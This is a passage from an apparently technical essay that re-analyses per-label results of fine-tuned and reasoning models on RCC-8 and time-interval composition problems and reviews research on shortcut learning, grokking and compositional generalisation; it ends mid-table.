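In the example, F1 is 0.33 for po and 1.00 for eq. Macro F1, the plain average over the labels, is 0.64. It weights every label equally, however rare, while accuracy weights every problem equally. Cohn and Blackwell faced a similar choice in QSTRBench and weighted every question equally. Averaging by calculus first would have given the 15 questions about points on a line as much influence as the 675 about intervals and their durations.

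If a model never predicts a label, its precision for that label is zero divided by zero, which software usually prints as 0.00. A precision of 0.00 can therefore mean either that the model was wrong every time it predicted the label or that it never predicted it.

### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

Khalid and colleagues print precision, recall, F1 and the number of problems for each label, but not the number of correct answers. We can recover that number by multiplying recall by the number of problems. For tppi, a recall of 1.00 on 13 problems means 13 correct answers. Dividing this by the precision of 0.72 shows that the model answered tppi 18 times. The counts below all come from this kind of arithmetic:

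| Relation | Qwen: problems | Qwen: times given | Qwen: correct | o3-mini: problems | o3-mini: times given | o3-mini: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dc | 13 | 28 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| ec | 12 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| po | 11 | 14 | 2 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| tpp | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| ntpp | 17 | 0 to 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| tppi | 13 | 18 | 13 | 2 | 0 to 5 | 0 |
| ntppi | 13 | 19 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
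| eq | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | | 46 | 50 | | 24 |

The recall figures support a Qwen sample of 100, not the 50 in the caption. Qwen's recall of 0.09 for tpp requires at least 11 tpp problems.

Qwen and o3-mini have almost the same accuracy, 46% and 48%, but they do well on different relations. Qwen is right on all 36 problems with the answer eq, tppi or ntppi, but on only 10 of the 64 problems (16%) with the other five answers, where random guessing would get about eight. o3-mini does better on those other five, solving 20 of 38 problems (53%), than on eq, tppi and ntppi, where it solves 4 of 12 (33%).

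Macro F1 would not have revealed this difference either. Averaging the eight F1 scores gives 0.44 for Qwen and 0.43 for o3-mini. (Khalid and colleagues report 0.38 for o3-mini. Dividing the same sum by nine instead of eight gives exactly that, so their software probably treated missing answers as a ninth label.)

On time intervals, Qwen answers 62 of 100 problems correctly and o3-mini 22 of 50. Composition produces some relations more often than others, so it helps to group them by frequency. Of the 72 compositions that determine a single relation without using "equals", 20 give "before", 20 give "after", seven give "during" and seven give "contains". The remaining 18 are spread across the other eight relations, and none give "equals".

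| Correct answer | Qwen | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| before, after, during, contains | 1 of 32 (3%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| the other nine relations | 61 of 68 (90%) | 11 of 35 (31%) |

Qwen solves all nine "starts" problems and none of the 13 "before" and "after" problems, which supports the view that it relies on surface cues. A "before" link can grow into a chain of many different relations, so the word "before" may not appear in the finished problem, whereas a "starts" link can grow only into "starts" and "equals" links unless the generator inserts a subgraph.

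Khalid and colleagues conclude that o3-mini applies the composition table fairly systematically but makes many errors. It gets some answers right for nearly every relation, yet solves only three of the six eq problems, even though finding a chain of eq links would solve them. Some of its failures are missing answers. Khalid and colleagues limited output to 15,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model writes), and o3-mini exceeded the limit most often on a few relations, including "equals" and "finished by". A missing answer lowers recall but not precision, which may be why o3-mini has a precision of 1.00 for "finished by" but a recall of only 0.17.

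### Default labels

Qwen answered dc 28 times and was right four times. Since 13% of the problems had the answer dc, 28 dc answers given at random would have been right between three and four times on average. Its recall of 0.31 for dc therefore reflects how often it gave that answer and is not evidence that it could distinguish dc problems from others.

In the interval results, Qwen's recall of 0.83 for "equals" is more misleading. Its precision is only 0.14, because it answered "equals" 35 or 36 times when only six problems had that answer. It answered with nine other relations a total of 57 times and was right every time. So it seems to give a specific answer when it detects a cue it can use, and "equals" in most other cases.

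Qwen's high recall on the "equals" problems can be explained without assuming that it recognised them. Those 57 correct answers leave 43 problems, including all six whose answer is "equals". Qwen answered "equals" to about 35 of the 43, or 81%. If it had chosen which ones at random, it would have solved about five of the six "equals" problems, and it did solve five.

The default labels here, meaning the answers that a model gives far too often, are dc and "equals". They make sense as a supplement to a shortcut, because a model that looks for cues will sometimes find none, and the training format still requires an answer. Qwen fell back on dc but was right only 14% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

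Models can overuse a label without being fine-tuned. o3-mini answered "before" on ten of the 50 interval problems, but that was the correct answer to only one of them, which it got right. It still used "before" much less often than Qwen used "equals".

### Does the trivial path rule explain the pattern?

Khalid and colleagues attribute the perfect score on eq to the chain of eq links that this answer requires, which fits well with the precision and recall of 1.00. They say that the model exploited "a similar insight" for tppi and ntppi, but that explanation has a problem of symmetry.

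Reversing every path in an RCC-8 problem produces its mirror image, which swaps tpp with tppi and ntpp with ntppi. The composition table is symmetric under this reversal. For example, tppi followed by ec allows ec, po, tppi and ntppi, and the mirror image, ec followed by tpp, allows ec, po, tpp and ntpp. Khalid and Schockaert's generator makes all random choices uniformly, so a problem and its mirror image should be equally likely.

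Qwen solves 1 of the 28 problems whose answer is tpp or ntpp, and all 26 whose answer is tppi or ntppi. A model that followed the trivial path rule for every relation would do equally well on both groups.

These samples are small, but large enough to rule out chance in the choice of test problems as the cause of the difference. If Qwen's true success rate on tppi and ntppi problems were p, it would solve 26 out of 26 with probability p²⁶. This falls to 2.5% when p is 0.868, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 100%. For 1 out of 28, the same method gives an interval from 0.1% to about 18%, far below the first.

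These results apply only to this trained model. Training again with a different random seed might produce a model that does well on tpp and badly on tppi, or equally well on both.

The counts show two further departures from the rule:

- **ec:** In the smallest two-path problems, 93% of those with the answer ec contain a trivial path. Subgraphs and longer starting paths lower this share in larger problems, but a model that used the rule for every relation should still do well on ec. Qwen solves 3 of 12.
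- **ntppi:** Only 43% of the smallest two-path problems with this answer contain a trivial path, and lengthening can remove it. A model that used the rule and otherwise guessed would solve about half of them. Qwen solves 13 of 13, so it probably also solves some that have no trivial path.

Qwen's precision also suggests that it did not rely only on trivial paths when answering tppi and ntppi. A trivial path proves its answer, so a model that gave these labels only on that basis would never be wrong when it did so. Qwen was wrong 5 of the 18 times it answered tppi and 6 of the 19 times it answered ntppi. It may have learned a looser pattern, such as answering tppi or ntppi when those labels are prominent in the graph. This pattern would be broader than the trivial path rule because it would not require a chain of eq links, but narrower because it would cover only some relations. The training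 objective does not require a model that finds a cue for one relation to find the mirror-image cue for another.

A general preference for certain labels is a weaker explanation. Qwen answered ntppi to 19 of the 100 problems and solved all 13 ntppi problems. If it had given those 19 answers regardless of content, it would have solved only two or three of the 13, so it must be responding to something in the input. A bias against tpp and ntpp could still stop it from giving those answers even when it had detected the right cue.

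After fine-tuning, Qwen answered tppi or ntppi 37 times and tpp or ntpp at most four times. If this reflects a bias, it is the opposite of the one in the models that Cohn and Blackwell tested on single compositions in 2024, without fine-tuning. The correct table contains tpp and ntpp exactly as often as tppi and ntppi, but GPT-3.5 Turbo listed tpp or ntpp 1,331 times and tppi or ntppi only 281 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, had a milder preference in the same direction, 1,137 to 828.

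Qwen may also have found the right relation but confused its direction, though this can explain only part of the gap. It missed 27 problems whose correct answer was tpp or ntpp, but wrongly answered tppi or ntppi only 11 times in total, so at least 16 of the 27 errors were not confusions of direction. The paper does not include a full confusion matrix, which would show how Qwen answered these problems.

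### Scores follow the answer codes

Another possible explanation comes from the number codes that the models use for their answers. Sorting Qwen's results by these codes produces a pattern that Khalid and colleagues do not discuss:

| Code | RCC-8 relation | Correct | Interval relation | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dc | 4 of 13 | equals | 5 of 6 |
| 2 | ec | 3 of 12 | before | 0 of 4 |
| 4 | po | 2 of 11 | after | 0 of 9 |
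| 8 | tpp | 1 of 11 | during | 1 of 10 |
| 16 | ntpp | 0 of 17 | contains | 0 of 9 |
| 32 | tppi | 13 of 13 | overlaps | 4 of 7 |
| 64 | ntppi | 13 of 13 | overlapped by | 5 of 5 |
| 128 | eq | 10 of 10 | meets | 9 of 9 |
| above 128 | none | | the remaining five | 38 of 41 |

For both calculi, Qwen correctly answers 16% of the problems whose answer has a code of 16 or less. When the code is higher, it correctly answers all 36 RCC-8 problems and 56 of the 62 interval problems (90%). Both default labels have the code 1.

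This would also explain why the symmetry breaks in RCC-8 but mostly holds for time intervals. An interval relation and its reverse have neighbouring codes, such as 2 and 4 for "before" and "after", and no pair has codes on opposite sides of the gap between 16 and 32. In RCC-8, tpp and ntpp are on the opposite side of that gap from their reverses, with codes 8 and 16 against 32 and 64.

If the codes matter, one possible reason is that the prompt also uses numbers for the nodes of the graph, though this is a guess. Two separate paths of nine links have 18 nodes, numbered from 0 to 17, so 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 can each mean either a node or a relation, while codes of 32 and above can only mean relations. A model could find it harder to learn when to give the ambiguous numbers as answers.

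The interval results fit both this explanation and the one about cues, because "before", "after", "during" and "contains" have low codes and are also the relations that composition produces most often. The RCC-8 results fit the explanation based on codes better. But this pattern was found after the fact in one fine-tuned model and needs a direct test, such as fine-tuning again with the codes shuffled. If the codes matter, part of Qwen's failure on tpp and ntpp comes from the answer format, and its low recall on those relations understates what it can infer.

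### Scoring rules separately in another task

Separate scores can reveal a shortcut outside relational puzzles too. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) describes a simulated workplace in which a model decides what to do with planned actions, such as purchase orders, when facts or permissions change. Suppose action A depends on a supplier's certificate, action B needs either that certificate or a separate inspection, and action C needs neither. If the certificate is found invalid but the inspection still stands, the model should withdraw A and go ahead with B and C. A program computes the correct decision for every action at every step, so a researcher can score each rule separately.

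Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-3B on this task four times. One run used an original set of 3,000 scenarios, in which no action ever kept its support through an alternative like the inspection. The other three used an enriched set of the same size, in which 534 scenarios contained such an alternative, and differed only in the wording of the system prompt. The results below are for 100 test scenarios built from dependency patterns that the training generators did not use as separate types:

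| Measure | No task training | Original set | Enriched set (three models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with the correct decisions | 54% | 79% | 88% to 92% |
| Wrongly withdrew an action that still had support | 0 of 34 | 26 of 34 | 0 or 1 of 34 |
| Withdrew an action whose permission had lapsed with a parent permission | 0 of 55 | 13 of 55 | 26 to 41 of 55 |
| Kept an action with independent permission | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 6 to 9 of 18 |
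| Scaled back the last action in a forbidden combination | 5 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 to 3 of 19 |

Training on the original set raised overall agreement by 24 percentage points, but the trained model withdrew most actions like B. In the original scenarios, no alternative ever made it wrong to withdraw an action that listed the failed fact. Withdrawing every such action is therefore a shortcut that works in training but fails when alternatives appear. The prompt stated the correct rule and gave an example, but the model still made the error. Abouzahra considers the results consistent with such a shortcut, and notes that behaviour alone cannot show what the model learned internally.

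Before training, the model withdrew only 3% of the actions that it should have withdrawn, so it rarely had a chance to withdraw the wrong one. Its zero errors therefore don't show that it understood alternatives. Recall for "equals" was high for a similar reason, since the model had a strong tendency to give that answer and scored well on the problems where it was correct.

The models trained on the enriched set correctly withdrew more actions whose permission had lapsed, but they also kept fewer actions that had permission of their own. They may have become more inclined to withdraw actions whenever someone revoked a permission. Neither training set contained forbidden combinations, and all four fine-tuned models handled these worse than two larger models without task training, which got 13 and 14 of the 19 cases right. This failure barely showed in the overall scores. In the scenarios built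 around forbidden combinations, the model trained on the original set matched 96% of the correct decisions, even though it failed all 19 cases where the rule applied.

The design limits what these comparisons can show about causes. Each of the four fine-tuned models comes from a single training run. Two earlier runs on original-style data, with different settings and test scenarios, wrongly withdrew 16 and 15 of 34 supported actions, so the error recurs. However, those runs had no enriched counterpart. The enriched set also differed in several ways at once, including how often permissions lapsed and how often later events restored an action's support. The untrained model's weights were stored at lower precision than those of the fine-tuned models, which may account for some of the difference between them but does not affect comparisons among the four fine-tuned models.

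### Breaking results down by table entry

A breakdown by answer label is still coarse, because many different compositions can contribute to the same label. In RCC-8, 33 of the 49 compositions without eq allow po, and none allows only po. Two problems with the answer po may therefore share no compositions. A recall of 0.50 for po could mean that a model gets every relevant composition right half the time, or that it always gets half of them right and always gets the rest wrong.

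Even perfect recall may not show that a model can compose relations. Trivial paths are so common in the smallest two-path problems with the answer tppi that a model could solve every problem in a small sample without ever composing tppi with tppi or tppi with tpp.

The finer alternative is to report results for each entry in the composition table. Cohn and Blackwell do this for QSTRBench, with a grid that shows how often a model got each composition right. For RCC-8, the best models got nearly every composition right. GPT-5 made one error in three runs of 64 compositions each.

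The grid is more informative for RCC-22, a larger calculus that also describes how concave regions lie around each other. GPT-5.2 failed in all three runs on 12 compositions that began with one of two relations, and on their 12 mirror images. Scoring by answer label would have spread these failures over many labels. The grid shows that they form a single pattern and that, unlike Qwen's errors, they match the symmetry of the calculus.

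Scores for single entries can also distinguish leaving out a possible relation from including an impossible one. In QSTRBench, most models left out more relations than they wrongly added, but five of the six best did the opposite. The difference matters when a problem has several paths, because leaving out the true relation on one path removes it from the intersection, while another path may still rule out a wrongly added relation.

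Asking about compositions one at a time does not test whether a model uses them correctly in a larger problem. For STaR problems, accuracy on each table entry would have to be inferred from the final answer, which is difficult. A path of nine links takes eight compositions, and a single step can involve several entries if several relations are still possible. Any of these entries might have caused a wrong answer. One solution is to test short problems whose answer depends on one or two entries. Another is to record which entries each large problem requires and estimate statistically how much each one lowers accuracy.

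The second approach needs many more answers than the 50 or 100 used in the published breakdowns. Fifty short problems for each entry would give a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. Leaving out compositions with "equals", that means 2,450 problems for RCC-8 and 7,200 for time intervals. It would take more large problems, because their entries overlap. STaR already has 6,400 RCC-8 test problems and 9,300 interval problems for each combination of path length and number of paths, so most of the effort would go into running the models.

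## Why training settles on a shortcut instead of the rule

Every STaR prompt contained the full composition table, yet the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B seems to have relied mostly on cues. The usual explanation is that many decision rules give the right answers to small problems, and the loss is equally low for all of them because it depends only on the answers. In this account, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to first reach a rule that is easy for the network to compute and correct on many examples.

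### How a shortcut uses up the loss

At each step, gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on a batch of examples, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It does not compare complete rules, so a mechanism usually develops only if an early, partial version of it already lowers the loss.

Skipping eq links and copying the one remaining label helps immediately on every problem with a trivial path. The composition table takes longer to help, because most problems without a trivial path require several look-ups and an intersection to get the right answer.

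Once a model has learned the shortcut, it also has less to gain from the rule. Suppose there are eight equally common answers and an untrained model gives each a probability of 1/8. Its loss on each problem is −ln(1/8), or 2.08. It then learns a shortcut that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on some problems, and it keeps guessing evenly on the rest. Its loss on each problem the shortcut solves is now 0.01.

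The push on the weights shrinks as well. If p is the probability of the correct answer, the loss changes with the network's score for that answer at a rate of 1 − p. This rate starts at 0.875 and falls to 0.01 on problems that the shortcut solves. Averaged over all problems:

| Problems the shortcut solves | Average loss | Push that remains |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.08 | 100% |
| 50% | 1.04 | 51% |
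| 67% | 0.69 | 34% |
| 90% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 2% |

Many of the problems that the shortcut solves could also have taught the model the composition table, for example through a second path without eq links. Once the model learns the shortcut, these problems contribute almost nothing to further training. Only the remaining problems still favour learning the rule, and a large network can lower its loss on those by memorising them.

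In the smallest two-path STaR problems, trivial paths cover about 67%, so a third of the training signal would remain. Coverage alone therefore doesn't explain why the models stopped where they did. Part of the remaining signal goes into learning which answers are common in problems with no trivial path. By the same count of two-path problems, this alone would cut the loss on those problems from 2.08 to about 1.6, without the model composing any relations. Training was also short, at most one pass through the data.

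### A network that could have represented the rule

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, can represent the rule for solving a set of logic problems called SimpleLogic. An inability to represent the rule therefore does not explain why BERT learns a shortcut. Each problem consists of facts (Alice is smart), rules (if smart and cautious, then sad) and a query (is Alice sad?). The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, which can take up to six steps.

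The researchers first set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one step of inference. This version solved every problem that required up to ten steps. They then trained ordinary BERT models on problems from two generators. The rule-first generator draws random facts and rules and computes which queries follow from them. The label-first generator assigns true or false to each statement and then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Both can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but with different frequencies.

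| Training problems | Test problems | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule-first | rule-first | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| rule-first | label-first | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| label-first | label-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| label-first | rule-first | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| both | both | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| both | altered label-first | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

The correct rule is the same in every row, so a model that had learned it would not fail when the generator changed. Training on both generators helped only until the researchers altered the label-first generator so that queries had more alternative proofs. Accuracy on six-step problems then fell almost to chance.

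BERT used the number of rules in the problem as one cue. Unlike a trivial path, the number of rules can't prove the answer to any particular problem. But adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so queries in problems with many rules are more often true. In the rule-first data, the answer was "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80.

Zhang, Li and colleagues then built a training set in which true and false answers were equally common for every number of rules up to 80. A model trained on it solved 68.1% of the six-step label-first problems, up from 57.3%. That is still far below its 94.4% on new problems of the kind it was trained on, so removing one cue left others in place.

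The number of problems needed rises quickly as more cues are removed together. In rule-first problems with 15 facts, 91% of the answers are "true", and balancing these would require generating at least 5.5 times as many problems. Fixing the average length of the rules as well raises the factor to 20, and fixing the number of rules raises it to 56. The researchers conclude that removing all such features is infeasible. They support this with an argument and a few examples, but did not identify the other cues that BERT used.

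### Familiar fragments and familiar functions

Exhaustive training on small problems does not necessarily prevent a model from learning a shortcut. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, nearly all those up to a certain size. They did the same with 142,000 problems about choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, and trained another model on 41,000 logic puzzles. The models were almost perfect on new problems of the trained sizes, but their accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

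To find out what the models had learned, Dziri and colleagues wrote each calculation as a graph of intermediate results. For every intermediate result in a test problem, they counted how often the whole calculation leading to it had appeared in the training data. These fragments had appeared much more often for problems the models solved than for problems they got wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that the models match fragments they have seen. But this is only a correlation, and frequent fragments may also be easier, such as multiplications by small digits.

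They also predicted which partial shortcuts a model would find, using relative information gain. This is the share of the uncertainty about an output Y that knowing an input X removes:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. For the last digit of a product, the last digits of the two factors give a value of 1, meaning that they fully determine it. In 1234 × 57, for example, 4 × 7 = 28, so the product ends in 8. The models learned this pattern. Like the trivial path, it is valid for problems of any size but leaves most of the product uncomputed.

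Research since GPT-3 has mostly examined which properties of the data make a model succeed or fail. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that a new combination of functions can look harder than it is. Their models received a string of six letters and a list of functions to apply in order. Some models, which the researchers call direct models, trained only on the final output, as the STaR models did.

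In one dataset, every function was a random one-to-one substitution of letters. A new sequence of these functions almost never has the same overall effect as one seen in training. After training on 80% of the sequences of a given length, the direct models solved none of the other 20%, even when a sequence had only two functions.

Adding an identity function, which leaves the string unchanged, made the same models almost perfect. If f and g are substitutions, then "f, identity, g" has the same effect as "f, g, identity". A model that has learned one of these sequences as a whole can give the right output for the other without working out the steps. Eq links play the same role in STaR paths.

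The similarity has limits. Pruthi and colleagues padded all sequences to the same total length, while the STaR test paths are longer than the training paths. With random substitutions, the direct models also failed completely when the number of non-identity functions changed.

In a second dataset, the functions were operations such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, so different sequences often had the same effect. The researchers varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training data. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose from nearly zero to roughly 80%. Fine-tuned versions of the pretrained model Gemma-3-1B showed the same pattern.

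Accuracy depends heavily on how equivalence is defined. The main analysis treated two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1% of inputs. Raising this threshold to 95% increased accuracy with no shared equivalents from 4% to 84%, because many partly equivalent sequences remained in the training data. The 4% figure therefore applies to sequences that behave very differently from everything in training.

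The other property that they studied is module coverage, which describes whether each function appears in the same positions and next to the same neighbours in training and testing. Poor coverage can leave the individual functions undetermined. If f always comes just before g, for example, the final outputs show what the pair does but not what f does alone. To measure the mismatch, the researchers compared how common each function was at each position:

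D = (1/k) × Σⱼ Σ_f P_test(f at position j) × ln[P_test(f at position j) / P_train(f at position j)]

D is zero when the frequencies match, and accuracy fell steadily as D rose. The same decline occurred in models trained on the intermediate outputs.

Models trained only on final outputs scored zero on random substitutions even though the researchers split those sequences at random, so poor coverage can't explain the failure.

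### Chains of signs and reused layers

A model can also learn a shortcut before it learns the rule, and later stop using the shortcut. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, observed this in a task that resembles composition along a single path. A LEGO problem gives a chain of assignments in shuffled order, such as c = −b; a = +1; b = −a. The network must output each variable's value, either 1 or −1. The intended method starts at a and works along the chain.

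The last variable is the only one that appears just once, and its value can also be found by counting the minus signs. It is 1 if the count is even and −1 if the count is odd. This always works on a single chain but can fail when a chain branches. For example, a = +1; b = −a; c = −a has two minus signs, but b and c are both −1.

Networks trained from scratch on chains of 12 variables learned the last variable before almost all the others. This suggests that they counted minus signs first, although the order of learning is indirect evidence. Accuracy on the last variable later dropped, then rose along with accuracy on the other variables, so the networks seem to have replaced the shortcut.

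A second experiment tested whether the shortcut did harm. One group of networks trained on only the first five variables, and another also received the correct value of the last variable. The second group did worse on the variables just after the first five, despite having more information.

The design of the network also mattered. BERT is a transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, which passes its input through a stack of layers. Each BERT layer has its own weights, while ALBERT, a variant of BERT, uses the same weights in every layer. If one ALBERT layer learns to carry a value from one variable to the next, every other layer can too.

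After training from scratch on the first six variables, BERT was only slightly better than chance on the seventh. ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth and better than chance on the ninth. ALBERT's fewer weights did not explain the difference, because a narrow BERT with about as many weights failed even on the variables it had trained on.

In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) extended LEGO to several related tasks that a network learns one after another. They trained BERT and ALBERT on chains of four variables and tested them on chains of six. Both reached 100% accuracy on the fourth variable of the first task. On the fifth and sixth, BERT scored about 50%, which is chance, while ALBERT did much better.

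The researchers also looked at attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. In a small ALBERT, each assignment drew mainly on the one before it in the chain, as the intended method would require. In a small BERT, attention in the later layers concentrated on a single symbol in the first assignment. Redman and colleagues read this as a sign of a shortcut, but note that only further tests could show whether these patterns produce the answers.

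When the researchers gradually combined the tasks during training, the small ALBERT did about as well as one trained on the full combined task from the start, but BERT did not catch up. This suggests that learning a shortcut first can make the general rule harder to learn later.

It is uncertain how far this applies to STaR. Like BERT, the fine-tuned models have separate weights in each layer, but they had already been trained on huge amounts of text. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues found that pretrained BERT learned the last variable no earlier than the others and generalized much better to longer chains. They suggest that it learned the intended method so quickly that the shortcut had no time to develop. Pretraining can therefore change which rule a model learns first, though it was evidently not enough for Qwen.

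### When the data favour a heuristic

Two recent studies analyze the training process mathematically. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to decide which nodes of a graph are connected by some path. Each training graph had 20 nodes, and any two nodes had an 8% chance of being linked. Two-layer transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs, but when the graphs were made of two separate ten-node chains, they got almost none entirely right.

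In random graphs, two nodes with many links are usually connected by a path, so counting links is a good heuristic. It fails when a graph consists of two separate groups in which every node is linked to every other node in its group. All the nodes then have many links, but no path joins the groups.

The researchers proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can follow paths of up to 3ᴸ links and that, with non-negative weights, it cannot solve every graph with longer paths. Two layers are therefore enough for a ten-node chain, which has nine links, so a lack of capacity did not cause the failure. They traced the failure to training graphs with paths over the 3ᴸ limit, which the network cannot solve by following links. It can still lower its loss on these graphs by counting links.

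The simplified network's weights can be divided into a part that follows links and a part that counts them. At first both parts grow, because both help with easy pairs of nodes. Disconnected graphs then weaken the counting part, because it predicts connections that don't exist. Pairs of connected nodes that are too far apart for the network to trace strengthen it. A small share of these distant pairs did no harm, but with a larger share the network kept the counting heuristic.

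When the researchers removed the graphs with overly long paths, standard two-layer transformers learned to solve the separate chains. Making the graphs too easy caused a different problem. A one-layer network can follow three links, but it failed on three-link chains after training on graphs with paths of at most two.

Shortcuts on STaR may also have a cause unrelated to ease of learning. The fine-tuned models had to answer without writing down intermediate results, and some problems may need more steps than the models can carry out internally. On those problems, only a shortcut or memorisation could lower the loss. Nobody has measured this limit for the models that Khalid and colleagues used.

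*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies a simpler choice between a shortcut and a rule. Each sequence contains a trigger symbol followed by another symbol, and the network has to repeat the second symbol when the trigger appears again. The general method, known as an induction head, is to find the earlier trigger and copy the symbol after it. But in the training data, the number ℓ of irrelevant symbols before the first trigger always equals the number between the trigger's two appearances, so the network can also be right every time by copying from a position halfway back.

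Both methods begin to form in the first training step. The positional method needs a separate association for each ℓ, while the general method uses the same one for all of them. More variety in ℓ therefore weakens the positional method relative to the general one. If qₗ is the share of training sequences with a given ℓ, the balance depends on

R = max(qₗ/ℓ) / Σ(qₗ/ℓ)

If every sequence has ℓ = 3, R is 1. If ℓ ranges evenly from 3 to 8, R is about 0.27. The researchers proved that the network learns the general method when R is below one threshold and fails on some new arrangements when R is above another. Both thresholds are proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of different triggers. More triggers make the general method harder to learn because each trigger receives a smaller share of the training signal.

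The proof covers a one-layer network and a single large update to each of its two weight matrices. In experiments with ordinary training, a three-layer transformer showed the same change from shortcut to rule, but less sharply.

Varying the length of paths would weaken a shortcut that copies from a fixed position, because that position is right for only one length. It would not weaken the trivial path rule in the same way, since skipping eq links works at any length. The composition table is more like a task with many triggers, because each entry applies to only some of the training examples. This disadvantage would disappear if the model learned one general way to look up entries in the table given in the prompt.

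### When long training produces the general rule

Networks do sometimes learn a general rule long after they have fitted the training data, which researchers call grokking. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on composition. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on random facts about 2,000 invented entities and on two-step conclusions from those facts. A real-world equivalent is concluding that Barack's wife was born in 1964 from the facts that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964.

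After about 14,000 updates, the network answered over 99% of the training examples correctly but at most 9.2% of new two-step questions. Accuracy on those questions came close to 100% only after about 50 times as many updates as it took to fit the training data.

The delay depended on the ratio of two-step conclusions to single facts in training. The results above are for a ratio of 7.2. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio had no such effect, so the mix of data mattered more than the amount. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) gives a minimum ratio for each relation of about 3.6 for slow generalization and up to 18 for faster generalization, though these thresholds are approximate and depend on the network.

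Wang and colleagues explain this by how much each solution has to store. If there are A single facts and the ratio is φ, memorising everything means storing (1 + φ)A items. The general solution needs at most 2A, because it stores the facts once in the lower layers for the first step and again in the upper layers for the second. At a ratio of 18, memorising takes 19A items and the general solution at most 2A. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that store less. Consistent with this, more weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

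The general solution did not extend to facts that appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a two-step conclusion. Even after two million updates, the network could not combine these facts with each other. The researchers attribute this to training that did not favor storing them in the upper layers, where the second step takes place. But in a task that compared two entities, the network did generalize to facts it had never used in a comparison.

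Sharing weights between layers, as ALBERT does, could close this gap by giving every layer access to the same facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested such a network and found that its ability to reason with new facts was more limited than expected. The paper also questions Wang and colleagues' view that their network mostly memorised whole conclusions at first and formed the second step later. In the newer experiments, networks followed the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data before and after grokking. According to the paper, grokking only connects memorised facts to a structure that already exists.

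Long training does not always help. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication for 420,000 updates, or 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000, but accuracy on larger problems did not improve. They suggest that the task may have been too difficult and that grokking might still have appeared later. The case where long training worked was also easier in one respect, because the new questions had two steps, like the training questions.

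The storage argument is also weaker against the trivial path rule than against memorisation. Memorising takes more storage as the training set grows, but the instruction to skip eq links takes the same small amount for a thousand problems as for a million. Only problems without a trivial path increase the storage that the combined strategy needs. For the composition table to take less storage than the combined strategy, the training data would need many such problems, varied enough that memorising them takes more storage than learning the table.

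Khalid and colleagues stopped training when the validation loss levelled off, so they did not test whether grokking would occur on STaR. An early plateau does not rule out later improvement, since Wang and colleagues' network was still getting over 90% of new questions wrong when it had already fitted its training data.

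## Tests that tell a shortcut from a rule

Since trivial paths work in graphs of any size, researchers can't tell from a single out-of-distribution score whether a model relies on them or applies the composition table with some errors. They need problems on which the shortcut and the rule lead to different results.

### Splitting the test set

The easiest test uses existing problems. A short program can check each one for a trivial path, and researchers can compare the model's accuracy on problems with and without such a path. A large gap would suggest that the model relies on trivial paths.

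Khalid and colleagues report this split only for reasoning models, so the evidence against their fine-tuned models comes mainly from the scores for each relation. If the researchers kept the 1,800 RCC-8 answers from each fine-tuned model, they could add the split without running the models again.

Such a gap does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because a trivial path also makes a problem easier for a model that uses the table. Accuracy on the problems without a trivial path is more informative. The baseline for this accuracy is higher than one in eight, because a model can learn which answers are common among these problems.

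Making the split within each answer also helps, because it would show directly whether the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B's perfect recall on ntppi includes problems without a trivial path.

### Editing one link

Problems with and without a trivial path may differ in other ways, such as the number of compositions they require. Matched pairs avoid most of these differences. To make each pair, the experimenter changes one link in a problem with a trivial path so that the path disappears but the answer stays the same.

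Here is a series of small RCC-8 problems about regions a and c. Each differs from the one above it by a single label:

| Problem | Path through d | It allows | Path through b | It allows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | eq, po | po | ec, ntpp | po, tpp, ntpp | po |
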